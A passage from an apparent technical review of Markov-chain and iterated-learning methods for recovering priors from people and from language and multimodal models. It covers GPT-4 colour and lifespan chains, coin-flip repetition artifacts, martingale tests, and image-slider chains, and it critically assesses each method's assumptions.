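In a small example of this cancellation, each learner sees a drawing of a face, guesses whether the person is happy or sad, and draws a face in that mood for the next learner. Happy people smile in 80% of drawings and sad people in 20%. The learners' prior gives "happy" a probability of 75%. If the current guess follows the prior, the next drawing shows a smile with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. A smile makes "happy" 92% probable and a frown makes it 43% probable. The next guess is therefore "happy" with probability 0.65 × 0.92 + 0.35 × 0.43, which is 75% again. If a chain starts from "sad", the probability of "happy" rises towards 75%, reaching 53% after one learner, 68% after two and 73% after three.

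The guesses come to follow the prior because it influences every one of them, whereas the starting data directly influence only the first. This holds however much data each learner sees, although the chain converges more slowly when the data are more informative. If people never drew the wrong expression, a chain that started at "sad" would stay there, and the theorem would not apply. The drawings also settle into a fixed distribution, the same one produced by sampling a mood from the prior and then sketching it.

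Griffiths and Kalish point out that this procedure is also a Gibbs sampler whose two coordinates are the hypothesis and the data. Zhu and Griffiths relied on the theorem when they chained GPT-4's guesses about lifespans.

#### Learners who pick the best guess

The result changes completely if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. In the example, a learner with a prior of 75% calls every smile happy and every frown sad. The chain then switches between the moods with probability 20% in both directions, so it spends half its time at each. A stronger prior can have the opposite effect:

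| Prior probability of "happy" | Share of "happy" if learners sample | Share of "happy" if learners pick the most probable mood |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 85% | 100% |

With a prior of 85%, even a frown isn't enough evidence for "sad", and the chain never leaves "happy".

Griffiths and Kalish work through a similar case with two languages that agree about some objects and not others. If the languages agree half the time and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, the favoured language ends up with a share of about 95%, whether its prior probability is 55% or 90%. In general, hypotheses with a high prior still end up with larger shares, but how much larger depends on the data and the noise. A researcher who sees a 95% share can therefore tell which language the learners prefer, but can tell very little about how strongly they prefer it.

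#### A game of Telephone

Serial reproduction is a closely related method in which people try to repeat what they heard or saw, without stating a hypothesis. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, ran it as a web-based game of Telephone with 266 people and 40 test sentences. Each person listened to a recording and recorded what they thought they heard, and the next person listened to that new recording. Over many steps, a sentence about teeth breaking up food became "the key ended up opening the lock". In the Bayesian account, the hypothesis is the sentence the listener believes they heard, and the prior is what they expect other people to say.

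The chains moved closer together as their sentences changed, but Meylan and colleagues do not claim that the chains had fully settled. Participants could flag recordings that made no sense, and software rejected recordings whose length differed too much from that of the previous one. These checks kept the experiment usable, but the chain's steps were therefore not purely the listeners' guesses.

Meylan and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment with mathematical functions, in which each person saw a few points, guessed the curve behind them, and passed on points from that curve to the next person. Chains that began with complicated curves nearly all ended with straight lines, mostly rising ones. Since different starting curves led to the same kind of answer, the lines very likely reflect what people expected rather than the curves the chains began with.

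### Recovering a prior and a likelihood together

In many iterated-learning experiments, a computer generates the next data from the person's guess, using a likelihood that the researcher chose. The theorem then applies only if the person assumes the same likelihood. In the example with the two moods, suppose a learner believes that happy people smile in 80% of drawings and sad people in 20%, but the computer uses 95% and 5%. The chain settles at 82% for "happy" instead of the true prior of 75%.

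*PriorProbe* (Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2026) avoids this by having the person supply both parts. In a face trial, the person sees an emotion word and picks the face that fits it better, as in the fish experiments. In a categorisation trial, the person sees the chosen face and picks the better of two emotion words. The face trials depend on the likelihood, p(face|emotion), and the categorisation trials on the posterior, p(emotion|face), which together determine the prior.

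In an example with only two faces and two moods, a person picks the smiling face over the frowning one 80% of the time for "happy" and 20% of the time for "sad", so the smile is four times as probable given "happy" as given "sad". Shown the smile, the same person picks "happy" over "sad" with odds of 12 to 1. Dividing 12 by 4 gives prior odds of 3 to 1 in favor of "happy", or a prior probability of 75%.

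The real experiment used seven emotions and computer-generated faces that varied along 16 dimensions. Random changes in so many dimensions would mostly produce faces that fit none of the emotions, so Yan and colleagues used ResEmoteNet, a network trained to recognise facial expressions, to propose plausible faces and words. This saves trials but biases the chain towards combinations to which the network assigns high probability. They corrected for this bias by dividing each sample's weight by the probability that the network assigned to the chosen emotion. An answer with a probability of 2% therefore counts 25 times as much as one with a probability of 50%, so a few unusual answers could have a large effect on the estimated prior.

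Each of 55 people completed 1,000 trials. They then named the emotion in 65 photographs of celebrities, chosen because ResEmoteNet gave no emotion more than a 25% chance. The network alone correctly predicted 23.9% of people's answers, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Multiplying its probabilities by each person's prior raised this to 37.1%, and predictions improved for 49 of the 55 people. Priors averaged over everyone helped less than individual ones. On an ordinary test of clearer faces, adding the priors barely changed the network's accuracy of about 77%.

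This is encouraging evidence that the method recovers something stable about each person, but it's less certain that all of it is a prior over emotions. A person who likes to answer "neutral" when in doubt would pick that word more often in both the categorisation trials and the later test, so the estimated prior would include this habit and predict the answers better because of it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that 65 photographs is a small test, that they did not measure how consistently people answered the same question twice, and that the experiment took an hour and a half per person.

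PriorProbe measures people's priors. ResEmoteNet proposes the stimuli and later receives the person's prior as a correction, but the experiment doesn't estimate ResEmoteNet's own prior. Estimating a model's prior this way would require a model that can answer both kinds of trial.

### Choices that are too sharp or too noisy

All of these methods depend on how people turn probabilities into answers. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for choices that are more or less decisive than probability matching by raising both probabilities in the Barker rule to a power γ. The chain then samples from the distribution raised to the same power. For the lemon with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are:

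| Choices | Yellow | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier than matching (γ = 0.5) | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Probability matching (γ = 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sharper than matching (γ = 3) | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 |
| Always the more probable colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The chain preserves the order of the colours and the position of the peak, but not the spread. A researcher can't detect this distortion from the chain, however many trials it has, because a person who sharpens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with γ = 3 makes each choice with the same probability as one who matches 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. The researcher could estimate γ by first training the person on a known distribution, as in the fish experiments, although γ might differ for another task.

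The last row is the most serious case. If a person always picks the more probable stimulus, the chain only moves to more probable stimuli and stays at a peak once it reaches one. If the proposed changes are small, the chain may not reach the highest peak, because it can't cross a less probable region. Chains from different starting points could then stop at different colours, which a researcher might mistake for a prior with several peaks. Slider chains have the same problem, since a person who responds without noise would always move each slider to its best position. A chain needs some randomness to explore, so a researcher who replaces the person with a neural network usually has to sample from the network's output probabilities.

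PriorProbe has this problem too. If someone sharpens both kinds of choice with γ = 3, the prior odds of 3 to 1 for "happy" in the example become 27 to 1. In less symmetrical cases, the error would also favour emotions whose typical faces vary little.

Some departures from the rule are less harmful. Sanborn and colleagues considered people who sometimes ignore the category and keep the stimulus from the previous trial. This slows the chain but leaves its stationary distribution unchanged, because it makes moves in both directions less likely by the same proportion. People who sometimes pick the new stimulus regardless of the category do change the distribution. With only yellow and orange to choose from, doing so on half of the trials would reduce the ratio between them from 2:1 to 1.25:1. In simulations, this kind of bias mostly widened the distribution and left its peaks roughly in place.

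The category may also change during the experiment. In a pilot study where all the training came before the choices, the chains for one person met and then moved up and down together, apparently because the test fish were altering the person's idea of a farm fish. R-hat would not reliably detect this drift, since chains that drift together have similar values. Sanborn and colleagues reduced the drift by mixing training trials with the choices.

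The method also assumes that the background distribution g is flat, which a chain can't check. If g isn't flat, the chain samples in proportion to p(x|c) divided by g(x). Someone who believes that half of the other objects on the screen are yellow, a quarter orange and a quarter green would treat yellow as weak evidence for a lemon. Yellow and orange would then each get 43% of the samples and green 14%, even though they expect twice as many yellow lemons as orange ones. Asking which stimulus is more likely to have come from the category, instead of which one did, might help people ignore g, but the wording made no clear difference in the fish experiment.

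### Rescaling the sliders

The distribution that a chain recovers also depends on which quantity the researcher uses to vary the stimuli. A person with no preference about the size of a circle would accept every proposal half the time. If a slider sets the circle's radius, up to 10 centimetres, the chain visits all radii equally, and half of the samples have a radius below 5 centimetres. If the slider sets the area instead, the chain visits all areas equally. A circle with a radius of 5 centimetres has a quarter of the maximum area, so only a quarter of the samples are that small, and the same person seems to expect large circles.

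Stretching part of a slider increases the share of samples that come from that part, because more positions produce those stimuli. A density is a probability per unit of something, and the researcher chooses the unit. Harrison and colleagues used hue, saturation and lightness instead of amounts of red, green and blue because equal steps on those scales correspond better to how people see colour. For the fruit, Sanborn and colleagues asked people which shapes were most alike and built a map that places similar fruit close together. Plotting finished samples on such a map makes them easier to interpret, but doesn't change the proportion of each kind. To change the proportions, the researcher would have to weight the samples or run the chain on the map itself.

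An image generator makes this harder to notice. Harrison and colleagues found that white faces were common in their samples and that StyleGAN's training photographs were probably part of the reason. If most slider settings produce white faces, even an indifferent participant will end up with mostly white faces. Running the sliders at random shows how much of a result comes from the generator. Comparing two concepts is also safer than interpreting one, as long as the same judge answers equally decisively about both. At any given face, stretching a slider changes the densities for "trustworthy" and "intelligent" by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The same applies to the image-reading models that Cherep and colleagues studied with sliders.

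## Sampling chains run on language models

A language model can take the person's place in a chain of choices or guesses and answer thousands of questions cheaply. The first such experiments, in 2024, used GPT-4. Newer models have long since overtaken it, so the experiments are now mainly of interest as demonstrations of the method. The method requires a model's answers to follow certain rules, but later tests suggest they often don't.

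### Colours as number codes

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, studied the colours that GPT-4 associates with six objects. GPT-4 didn't see any colours. It read and wrote them as three numbers for hue (0 to 360), saturation and lightness (both 0 to 100). The target was p(x|c), the probability of each code given a word such as "lemon". Zhu and colleagues compared four methods, all at a temperature of 1:

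- Direct prompting asks for a code that matches the object.
- Direct sampling picks a code at random, asks whether it matches, and keeps it if the answer is yes.
- A choice chain offers the current code and a proposed one, in random order, and asks which matches better.
- A Gibbs chain hides one of the three numbers and asks GPT-4 to fill it in.

In the choice chain, nine in ten proposals were small changes, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 units in each number. The rest were completely random colours, which let the chain jump to distant regions. Each method ran for 500 iterations, and the last three ran four times from new starting points. The Gibbs chains usually reached an R-hat of 1.1 within 10 iterations. The choice chains took longer, as they do with people.

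Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4's distribution with human data from the averaged version of the earlier slider experiment. They divided the colour space into 18 × 10 × 10 = 1,800 bins and calculated the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no bin in common. The numbers in brackets are the distances between the most probable colours.

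| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | Choice chain | Gibbs chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 (9.2) | 0.96 (4.6) | 0.85 (4.0) | 0.95 (7.7) |
| Lemon | 1.00 (13.5) | 0.99 (5.0) | 0.95 (3.2) | 1.00 (9.3) |
| Strawberry | 0.80 (5.1) | 0.93 (5.5) | 0.93 (4.7) | 0.93 (9.1) |
| Grass | 1.00 (6.3) | 0.99 (5.9) | 0.98 (5.5) | 0.99 (6.5) |
| Eggshell | 0.98 (3.7) | 1.00 (4.9) | 0.96 (5.7) | 0.87 (3.6) |
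| Lavender | 1.00 (5.4) | 0.87 (3.8) | 0.81 (5.8) | 0.97 (3.6) |

The choice chain came closest to the human distribution for four of the six objects, but its distances, from 0.81 to 0.98, were still close to the maximum.

The measurement inflates these distances because 500 samples can't fill 1,800 bins. If GPT-4 and people had the same distribution, spread evenly over 200 bins, two independent sets of 500 samples from it would still be about 0.38 apart. If it were spread evenly over all 1,800 bins, they would be about 0.87 apart. Successive colours in a chain resemble each other, so 500 samples from a chain are equivalent to fewer than 500 independent ones. Averaging also narrows the human distribution, so GPT-4 could match individual people well and still get a poor score.

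The table ranks the methods by how closely their results match people's, so a better score wouldn't show that a method had recovered GPT-4's own distribution, either. If GPT-4's colour distribution differs from people's, an accurate method should give a large distance, and a method that distorts the answers could give a smaller one. Researchers could check BERT's recovered sentences against its training text, but they had no such standard for GPT-4's colours.

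The difference between the methods' results is some evidence about GPT-4 itself. The most probable lemon colour was 13.5 units from the human one under direct prompting but only 3.2 on average in the choice chains, so the two methods' answers were at least 10 units apart. They can't both be the most probable colour under a single p(x|c). GPT-4's choices may not have followed the Barker rule, or the probabilities behind its choices may differ from those behind the colour codes it writes. Zhu and colleagues state the rule as an assumption and call for more research on how language models respond.

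One possible violation is a preference for option A or option B. Random ordering stops this preference from favouring any colour, but the preference still distorts the results. If position alone decides half of the choices, a colour that is twice as probable as another will appear only 1.4 times as often.

### Twelve guesses about a lifespan

Zhu and Griffiths used GPT-4 for iterated learning, in which each guess is used to generate the data for the next. They ran 100 chains of 12 guesses in each experiment. In the lifespan experiment, the prompt might give a man's age as 40, and GPT-4 might predict that he will live to 78. The computer then picks a new age at random between 1 and 78, perhaps 63. If GPT-4 now predicts 82, the computer picks the next age at random between 1 and 82.

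A simplified version shows how quickly such a chain forgets its start. Suppose every man lives to either 60 or 80, and the model's prior gives 80 a probability of 70%. An age above 60 rules out the shorter life. An age of 60 or below is slightly more likely for a man who will die at 60, and it lowers the probability of 80 to

(0.7/80) / (0.7/80 + 0.3/60) = 63.6%

If the chain starts from a lifespan of 60, the first age can't be above 60, so the first guess is 80 with a probability of 63.6%. If that guess is 80, a quarter of the possible next ages are above 60, and the following guess is 80 with a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.636 = 72.7%. If the first guess is 60, the probability stays at 63.6%. Overall, the second guess is 80 with a probability of

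0.636 × 0.727 + 0.364 × 0.636 = 69.4%

This is already close to the prior of 70%. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that GPT-4's lifespan chains also converged after two steps. They estimated 11 steps for film takings and 10 for poem lengths, so chains of 12 were barely long enough for those.

For six everyday quantities, GPT-4's distributions peaked in the same places as people's. The largest difference was for the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's estimates were more realistic. Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

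### Predicting GPT-4's causal judgments

The causal experiment includes a more demanding check. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments were active without a certain protein and how many of another 16 were active with it. It then estimated two strengths: w₀, the chance that background causes activate a gene, and w₁, the chance that the protein does. If either can activate the gene independently, the chance that a fragment exposed to the protein is active is

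1 − (1 − w₀) × (1 − w₁)

With strengths of 0.3 and 0.7, this is 0.79, or about 13 fragments out of 16. The computer generated the next data from this formula. A second version of the experiment used a protein that can switch the gene off, with the formula w₀ × (1 − w₁). The chains settled after seven or eight steps.

Zhu and Griffiths then asked GPT-4 new questions of the same kind, with 8, 16 or 32 fragments in each group, and tried to predict its answers with three Bayesian models. One model used the recovered prior, one used a uniform prior, and one used a "sparse and strong" prior, which favours a few powerful causes. The errors in the table are root-mean-square differences between each model's predictions and GPT-4's answers.

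| Prior | Error, activating protein | Correlation, activating protein | Error, blocking protein | Correlation, blocking protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the chains | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

The recovered prior beats the sparse and strong prior in both cases. Its error is 0.02 lower than that of a uniform prior in one case and 0.01 higher in the other, and a uniform prior can be written down without running a chain. Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior, but these results support that conclusion only weakly.

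The check also can't distinguish well between priors, because the data largely determine the answers. If 4 of 16 unexposed fragments are active, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.28 for the background strength, and a moderately U-shaped prior gives 0.26. Errors of about 0.2 are much larger than this difference of 0.02, so most of the error must have another cause.

### How repetition imitates a prior

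In the coin experiment, GPT-4 received the results of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. This prediction set the coin's bias for the next 10 flips. Most chains ended close to 0% or 100% heads, as they had in similar experiments with people. If that distribution is GPT-4's prior, GPT-4 expects most coins to land almost always heads or almost always tails.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose a model simply repeats the observed proportion, so that 7 heads in 10 flips lead it to predict 70 in 100. If one round has ω heads, the next has

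ω′ ~ Binomial(10, ω/10)

The average of this distribution is ω, so the rule doesn't pull the chain in either direction. Individual chains still move by chance, and every chain eventually gets stuck at one of the two extremes. After 10 heads the model predicts 100 out of 100, so every later flip is heads, and after 0 heads every later flip is tails. A chain at 9 heads has a 35% chance of reaching 10 in the next round.

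The average also determines how many chains end up at each extreme. It starts at ω₀, the first number of heads, and never changes, so

10 × (share stuck at 10) + 0 × (share stuck at 0) = ω₀

If the chains start at 5 heads, half end at 10 and half at 0. These two peaks would come entirely from the procedure, though they look just like those of a symmetrical prior with two peaks. About 60% of the chains would already be stuck after 12 rounds, the length of Zhu and Griffiths' chains.

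This explanation makes a prediction that Cui and Yu could test. If a model samples from its posterior, the final distribution shouldn't depend on where the chain started. If it repeats proportions, the share of chains ending at 10 should be 30% after a start at 3 heads and 70% after a start at 7. They ran six models from different starting values, at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Does the start affect the final distribution? | Where the coin chains end |
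|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | At both extremes, in proportion to the start |
| GPT-4o | No | Almost entirely at 100% heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Little | Mostly at 0% heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | In a bell shape around 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No | In a bell shape around 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | Mostly at low values |

GPT-4o mini behaved as the explanation predicts. GPT-4o gave the same result from every start, but Cui and Yu don't think its prior is that all coins land heads. It avoided predicting 0 heads, even when shown none. If it predicts 5 heads in 100, the next ten flips have a 40% chance of including a head, so the chain can leave 0. It still can't leave 10, so all the chains eventually end up there. A model can therefore pass the starting-value test even if the chain hasn't recovered its prior, but failing the test is good evidence that the chain hasn't recovered it.

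Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its two peaks could still reflect a real prior. But Zhu and Griffiths describe its distribution as moving gradually towards the extremes, which repetition would also produce. Yet they estimate that the coin chains converged after one step. For the causal chains, they judged convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. If they used it for the coins too, it could easily have missed a distribution that was spreading equally in both directions.

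A researcher could also test whether a model merely repeats the observed proportion without running a chain, by asking the same question many times. After 7 heads in 10 flips, a model that repeats proportions would give 70% every time, while a model that samples from its posterior under a strongly two-peaked prior would give answers with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

### Fixed rules that forget their start

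In the lifespan task, all six models reached similar distributions from every starting value. Cui and Yu take this as a sign that the models were sampling. The lifespan that makes a man's current age most likely is that age itself, so a model that chose the best-fitting lifespan would predict that he is about to die, and the models didn't predict this.

However, a chain can stop depending on where it started even if the model follows a fixed rule, because the computer still picks each new age at random. In the example with two possible lifespans, a model that always gives the more probable answer would give 80 at every age. Wherever its chain started, the estimated prior would be 100% for 80 instead of the true 70%. The lifespan results therefore rule out one bad rule, but they don't establish that the models sample from their posteriors.

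The same problem affects the most striking use of the method. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 when AI would surpass humans in every area, supposing that AI reached human level by a given year. The computer then picked a new year for the question at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The chains settled on a median of 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. When asked directly, GPT-4 mostly said it couldn't make precise predictions or gave broad ranges, so the chains seem to uncover forecasts that ordinary questions don't.

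But a model that always added nine years to the year in the question would produce almost the same result. Picking a random year between 2024 and the last answer halves the distance from 2024 on average, and the model then adds nine years. The average settles at 2042, 18 years after 2024, because halving that distance removes nine years and the model adds them back. GPT-4's median could therefore reflect how long it expects AI to take to get from human level to superhuman level, rather than when it expects either to happen.

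### Imagined data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the underlying assumption that language models update their predictions by Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has seen 7 heads in 10 flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is then 8/12. The observer now imagines that flip, drawing it from this probability, and updates as if it were real. An imagined head raises the probability of heads to 9/13, and an imagined tail lowers it to 8/13. The average is

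8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12

Coin flips that a model generates itself contain no information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its prediction for the next flip. This is the martingale property. If the model's average prediction drifts as it generates more flips, its predictions don't match those of a Bayesian who assumes the order of the flips doesn't matter.

Falck and colleagues gave models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 a record of 50 coin flips and let them continue it. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Departures from that range were more common over 100 flips. Most models also failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task about symptoms and diagnoses. Some models' uncertainty also shrank at the wrong rate as they saw more data. GPT-3.5 was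 overconfident when it had seen little data, and its uncertainty then shrank too slowly.

Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. For iterated learning, the shorter runs are more relevant because each guess is a single answer to a new prompt. Small errors accumulate in a long run. If the chance of a mistake is 1% at each flip, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 flips is 63%.

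Unfortunately, a model can also satisfy the martingale property without sampling guesses from a posterior. A model that always uses the observed proportion as its probability passes the test, because

7/10 × 8/11 + 3/10 × 7/11 = 7/10

This rule also produced the false prior in the coin chains, so a researcher would need both the martingale test and a check on how much the guesses vary.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with newer models and more ordinary questions. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered the same multiple-choice question many times within one prompt, which included their earlier answers. In the paper's example for Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt beforehand removed much of the drift.

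Kim and colleagues compare the drift to burn-in and treat the later probabilities as the model's underlying belief, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. Llama answered 78% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when asked normally, but only 50% when told to answer repeatedly without the five initial answers in the prompt. Including those answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The instruction to answer repeatedly apparently changed Llama's answers, so a chain can settle on a distribution that differs from the model's distribution in ordinary conversation.

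Other recent evidence is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) studied five families of models without post-training and found that larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' rule more closely. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) is also fairly optimistic. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw one coin flip per turn and usually moved their predictions in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. The larger models' error would drive the chains in an iterated coin experiment to the extremes even faster than repetition does.

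### Random answers from post-trained models

Even a model that calculated its posterior perfectly would need to sample answers in proportion to their posterior probability. If it favoured the most probable answers too strongly, the chain would recover a sharpened version of the prior, as happens with people.

Current models are bad at random draws. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, with each digit equally likely. The post-trained version of Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%. For OLMo 3 7B, the figures were 69% and 14%. Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem in Qwen3. Gu and colleagues also told Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability. It chose one server so rarely that an attacker who knew its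 selection pattern would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against truly random inspections.

These models were instructed to be random, which is different from giving answers that reflect their own uncertainty about a man's lifespan. The results still give good reason to check the sampling assumption for each model, especially after post-training.

Sampling chains may work better on base models than on post-trained ones. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026), a language model redraws one variable at a time, given all the others in a shuffled order. In one test, the task was to generate random whole numbers from 0 to 99. When the base version of Llama 3.1 8B generated each number in a separate prompt, the distribution was badly biased. When it wrote a long list, each number depended on the ones before it. The Gibbs chain substantially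 reduced both problems, but some of the bias remained in the post-trained version.

As with BERT, the model's predictions for the separate variables may not fit any single distribution. The chain then settles on a compromise between them. Choi and colleagues prove that if the order of the variables doesn't affect the probabilities, this compromise matches what the model would write in one pass with the variables in random order. In practice the order usually does affect them, so the chain and the single pass give different distributions. A similar conflict could explain why GPT-4 favoured one lemon colour when writing a code and another when choosing between codes.

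Choi and colleagues argue that the compromise reflects a model's knowledge better. When the base version of Llama judged 64 answers to mathematics problems together, the chain was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a single pass in random order. This higher accuracy is a good reason to use the chain for reasoning, but it doesn't show that the chain is better at recovering what a model expects. Someone auditing a model needs to know those expectations, including the wrong ones. Choi and colleagues chose the burn-in length by rule of thumb and did not calculate R-hat.

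In another version of their method, the model chooses between the current value and a proposed one by the Barker rule. Cherep and colleagues apply the same combination to pictures.

### The prior a model states and the prior it uses

Asking a model to describe its prior takes much less computation than running a chain. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tested whether such a description matches the model's predictions. They used medical tasks, such as predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia from home sensor data. The predictions came from linear models, which give each feature a weight.

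They got the stated prior by asking language models, in 100 different wordings, for the likely mean and standard deviation of each weight. They got the prior in use by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a linear model and predict outputs for random inputs, without showing it any real examples. They then calculated which weights would produce those predictions.

The stated prior and the prior in use differed in all five medical tasks. The energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary infections. The prior in use was often centred near zero, as if the features had little effect on the outcome. Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo had relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when making predictions, though they accept that the stated prior could be the unreliable one.

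They also checked whether GPT-3.5 Turbo used Bayes' rule to update the prior it was using when given real examples. Its later predictions roughly matched a Bayesian update for diabetes but not for heart disease. In two other tasks, it stopped behaving like a linear model once given the examples, so the comparison wasn't reliable.

Even so, the stated priors helped a model for urinary infections reach good accuracy more than six months earlier in the data collection than it did with an uninformative prior. A stated prior can contain sound medical knowledge without describing how the language model itself makes predictions.

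### Priors from answer probabilities

If a question has only a few possible answers and the model's probabilities are available, a researcher may not need a chain. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability to that of a reference answer. They treat this log ratio as the sum of a prior that all the questions share, the evidence in the particular question, and noise. They don't assume that the model performs Bayesian inference.

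Their experiments use questions that contain no evidence for any answer. The formula for the prior then becomes very simple:

estimated log ratio = (sum of the observed log ratios) / (m + τσ²)

Here m is the number of questions, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ measures the pull towards zero that the researchers built into the estimate. With many questions, the result is almost exactly the average of the observed log ratios. Cheng and colleagues take their narrow error bars as a sign that the method identifies the priors well. The error bars show that the average is precise, but not that the model would use it as a prior when combining it with evidence.

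In one experiment, the task was to identify how far a code had shifted each letter along the alphabet. The coded texts were random letters, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. Gemma 3 4B still strongly favoured one small shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely.

A second experiment used questions about social groups that can't be answered from the information given, so the right response is "unknown". The standard bias score for this test combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses follow a stereotype. Gemma 3 4B got similar scores for disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability, it gave "unknown" a low probability and divided most of the rest between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. On religion, it usually favoured "unknown", but the remaining probability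 leaned towards the stereotyped answer. Developers might well address these two problems differently, but they can't tell them apart from the score alone.

The method requires every question to have the same short list of answers. A complete list of possible lemon colours, at the resolution of the codes GPT-4 used, would have almost 3.7 million entries, so a chain is still useful for colours.

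## Sampling the image expectations of four multimodal models

A chat model that accepts images can't write down a face the way GPT-4 could write a colour as three numbers, so Cherep and colleagues pair the model under study, the judge, with an image generator that draws faces for the judge to choose between. They argue that a model's internal structure shows what it can represent, not what it expects, and that any fixed set of stimuli leaves most possible inputs untested. The cat and dog classifiers, which have identical hidden layers but different priors, are a simple example of the first point.

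The chains showed some strong associations, such as one between eyeglasses and intelligence, but the results are much more reliable for two of the four models than for the other two.

### Making the sliders

The pictures come from FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model. The chain needs sliders that each change something recognisable in those images. Cherep and colleagues train them with a method that Gandikota, Wu and colleagues introduced in *SliderSpace* (2025).

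The method starts by generating thousands of pictures and converting each into a vector with CLIP. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. For each direction, the researcher trains an adapter, a small addition to the generator's weights, to minimise

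1 − cos(Δφ, v)

Here v is the direction and Δφ is the change in the picture's CLIP vector when the adapter is on. The loss is zero if Δφ points exactly along v. The slider sets how strongly the adapter acts.

Each adapter is small because it changes a weight matrix only by the product of one column and one row. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, that means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

Gandikota and colleagues call the aim semantic orthogonality, meaning that each slider moves the CLIP vector at right angles to the others. This prevents duplicate sliders, but it doesn't ensure that each slider controls a single human trait. Suppose smiles and earrings vary equally among the generated faces and often occur together. The main direction of variation then runs from faces with neither to faces with both, and the next runs from earrings without a smile to a smile without earrings. These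 directions are at right angles, but each mixes the two traits. Gandikota and colleagues also warn that the sliders inherit biases from CLIP's training data.

Cherep and colleagues trained 64 sliders for each of four kinds of image, then picked by hand ten for each kind that had recognisable and useful effects. This selection makes the results readable, but it brings back some of the weakness of a fixed stimulus set, because the chain can only find associations that involve the chosen sliders.

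### One trial of the chain

Suppose the target is "intelligent". The state of the chain is a list of ten slider settings, each between 0 and 1, and a trial goes as follows:

1. The computer draws a new random setting for one slider and leaves the other nine alone.
2. The generator draws one face from the current settings and one from the proposed settings.
3. The judge sees the two faces in random order, with the question "Which face better matches this adjective: intelligent?"
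4. The settings of the chosen face become the current ones, and the next trial changes the next slider.

The chosen face carries over, so most trials need only one new picture. The choice serves as a Barker step. If the judge's choices follow that rule, the settings z settle into the distribution

π(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z))

where ℓ(z) is the judge's implicit score for the face that z produces. If that score is the log of p(x|c), the chain samples from p(x|c).

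People in slider chains choose the position themselves, and GPT-4 did the equivalent for colours when Zhu and colleagues asked it for the missing number. With faces, the judge can't know what a setting of 0.7 looks like until the generator draws the picture, so the judge has to try a position, look at the result and try again. Cherep and colleagues observed models doing this with no limit on the number of rounds, and the models swung back and forth, explored the ends of the range and made tiny moves.

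They also rejected proposals that change all ten sliders at once. A large random change to ten features usually makes a good face worse, so the changes have to be small. According to a result they cite, the size of the changes must scale as 1/√d for d sliders, and the time to converge then grows in proportion to d. With ten sliders, each change would be about a third as large as with one. The better arguments for changing one slider at a time are that a single slider can cross its whole range in one trial and that faces that differ along one slider are probably easier to compare. The slower convergence alone doesn't favour it, since a full pass through ten sliders also takes ten choices.

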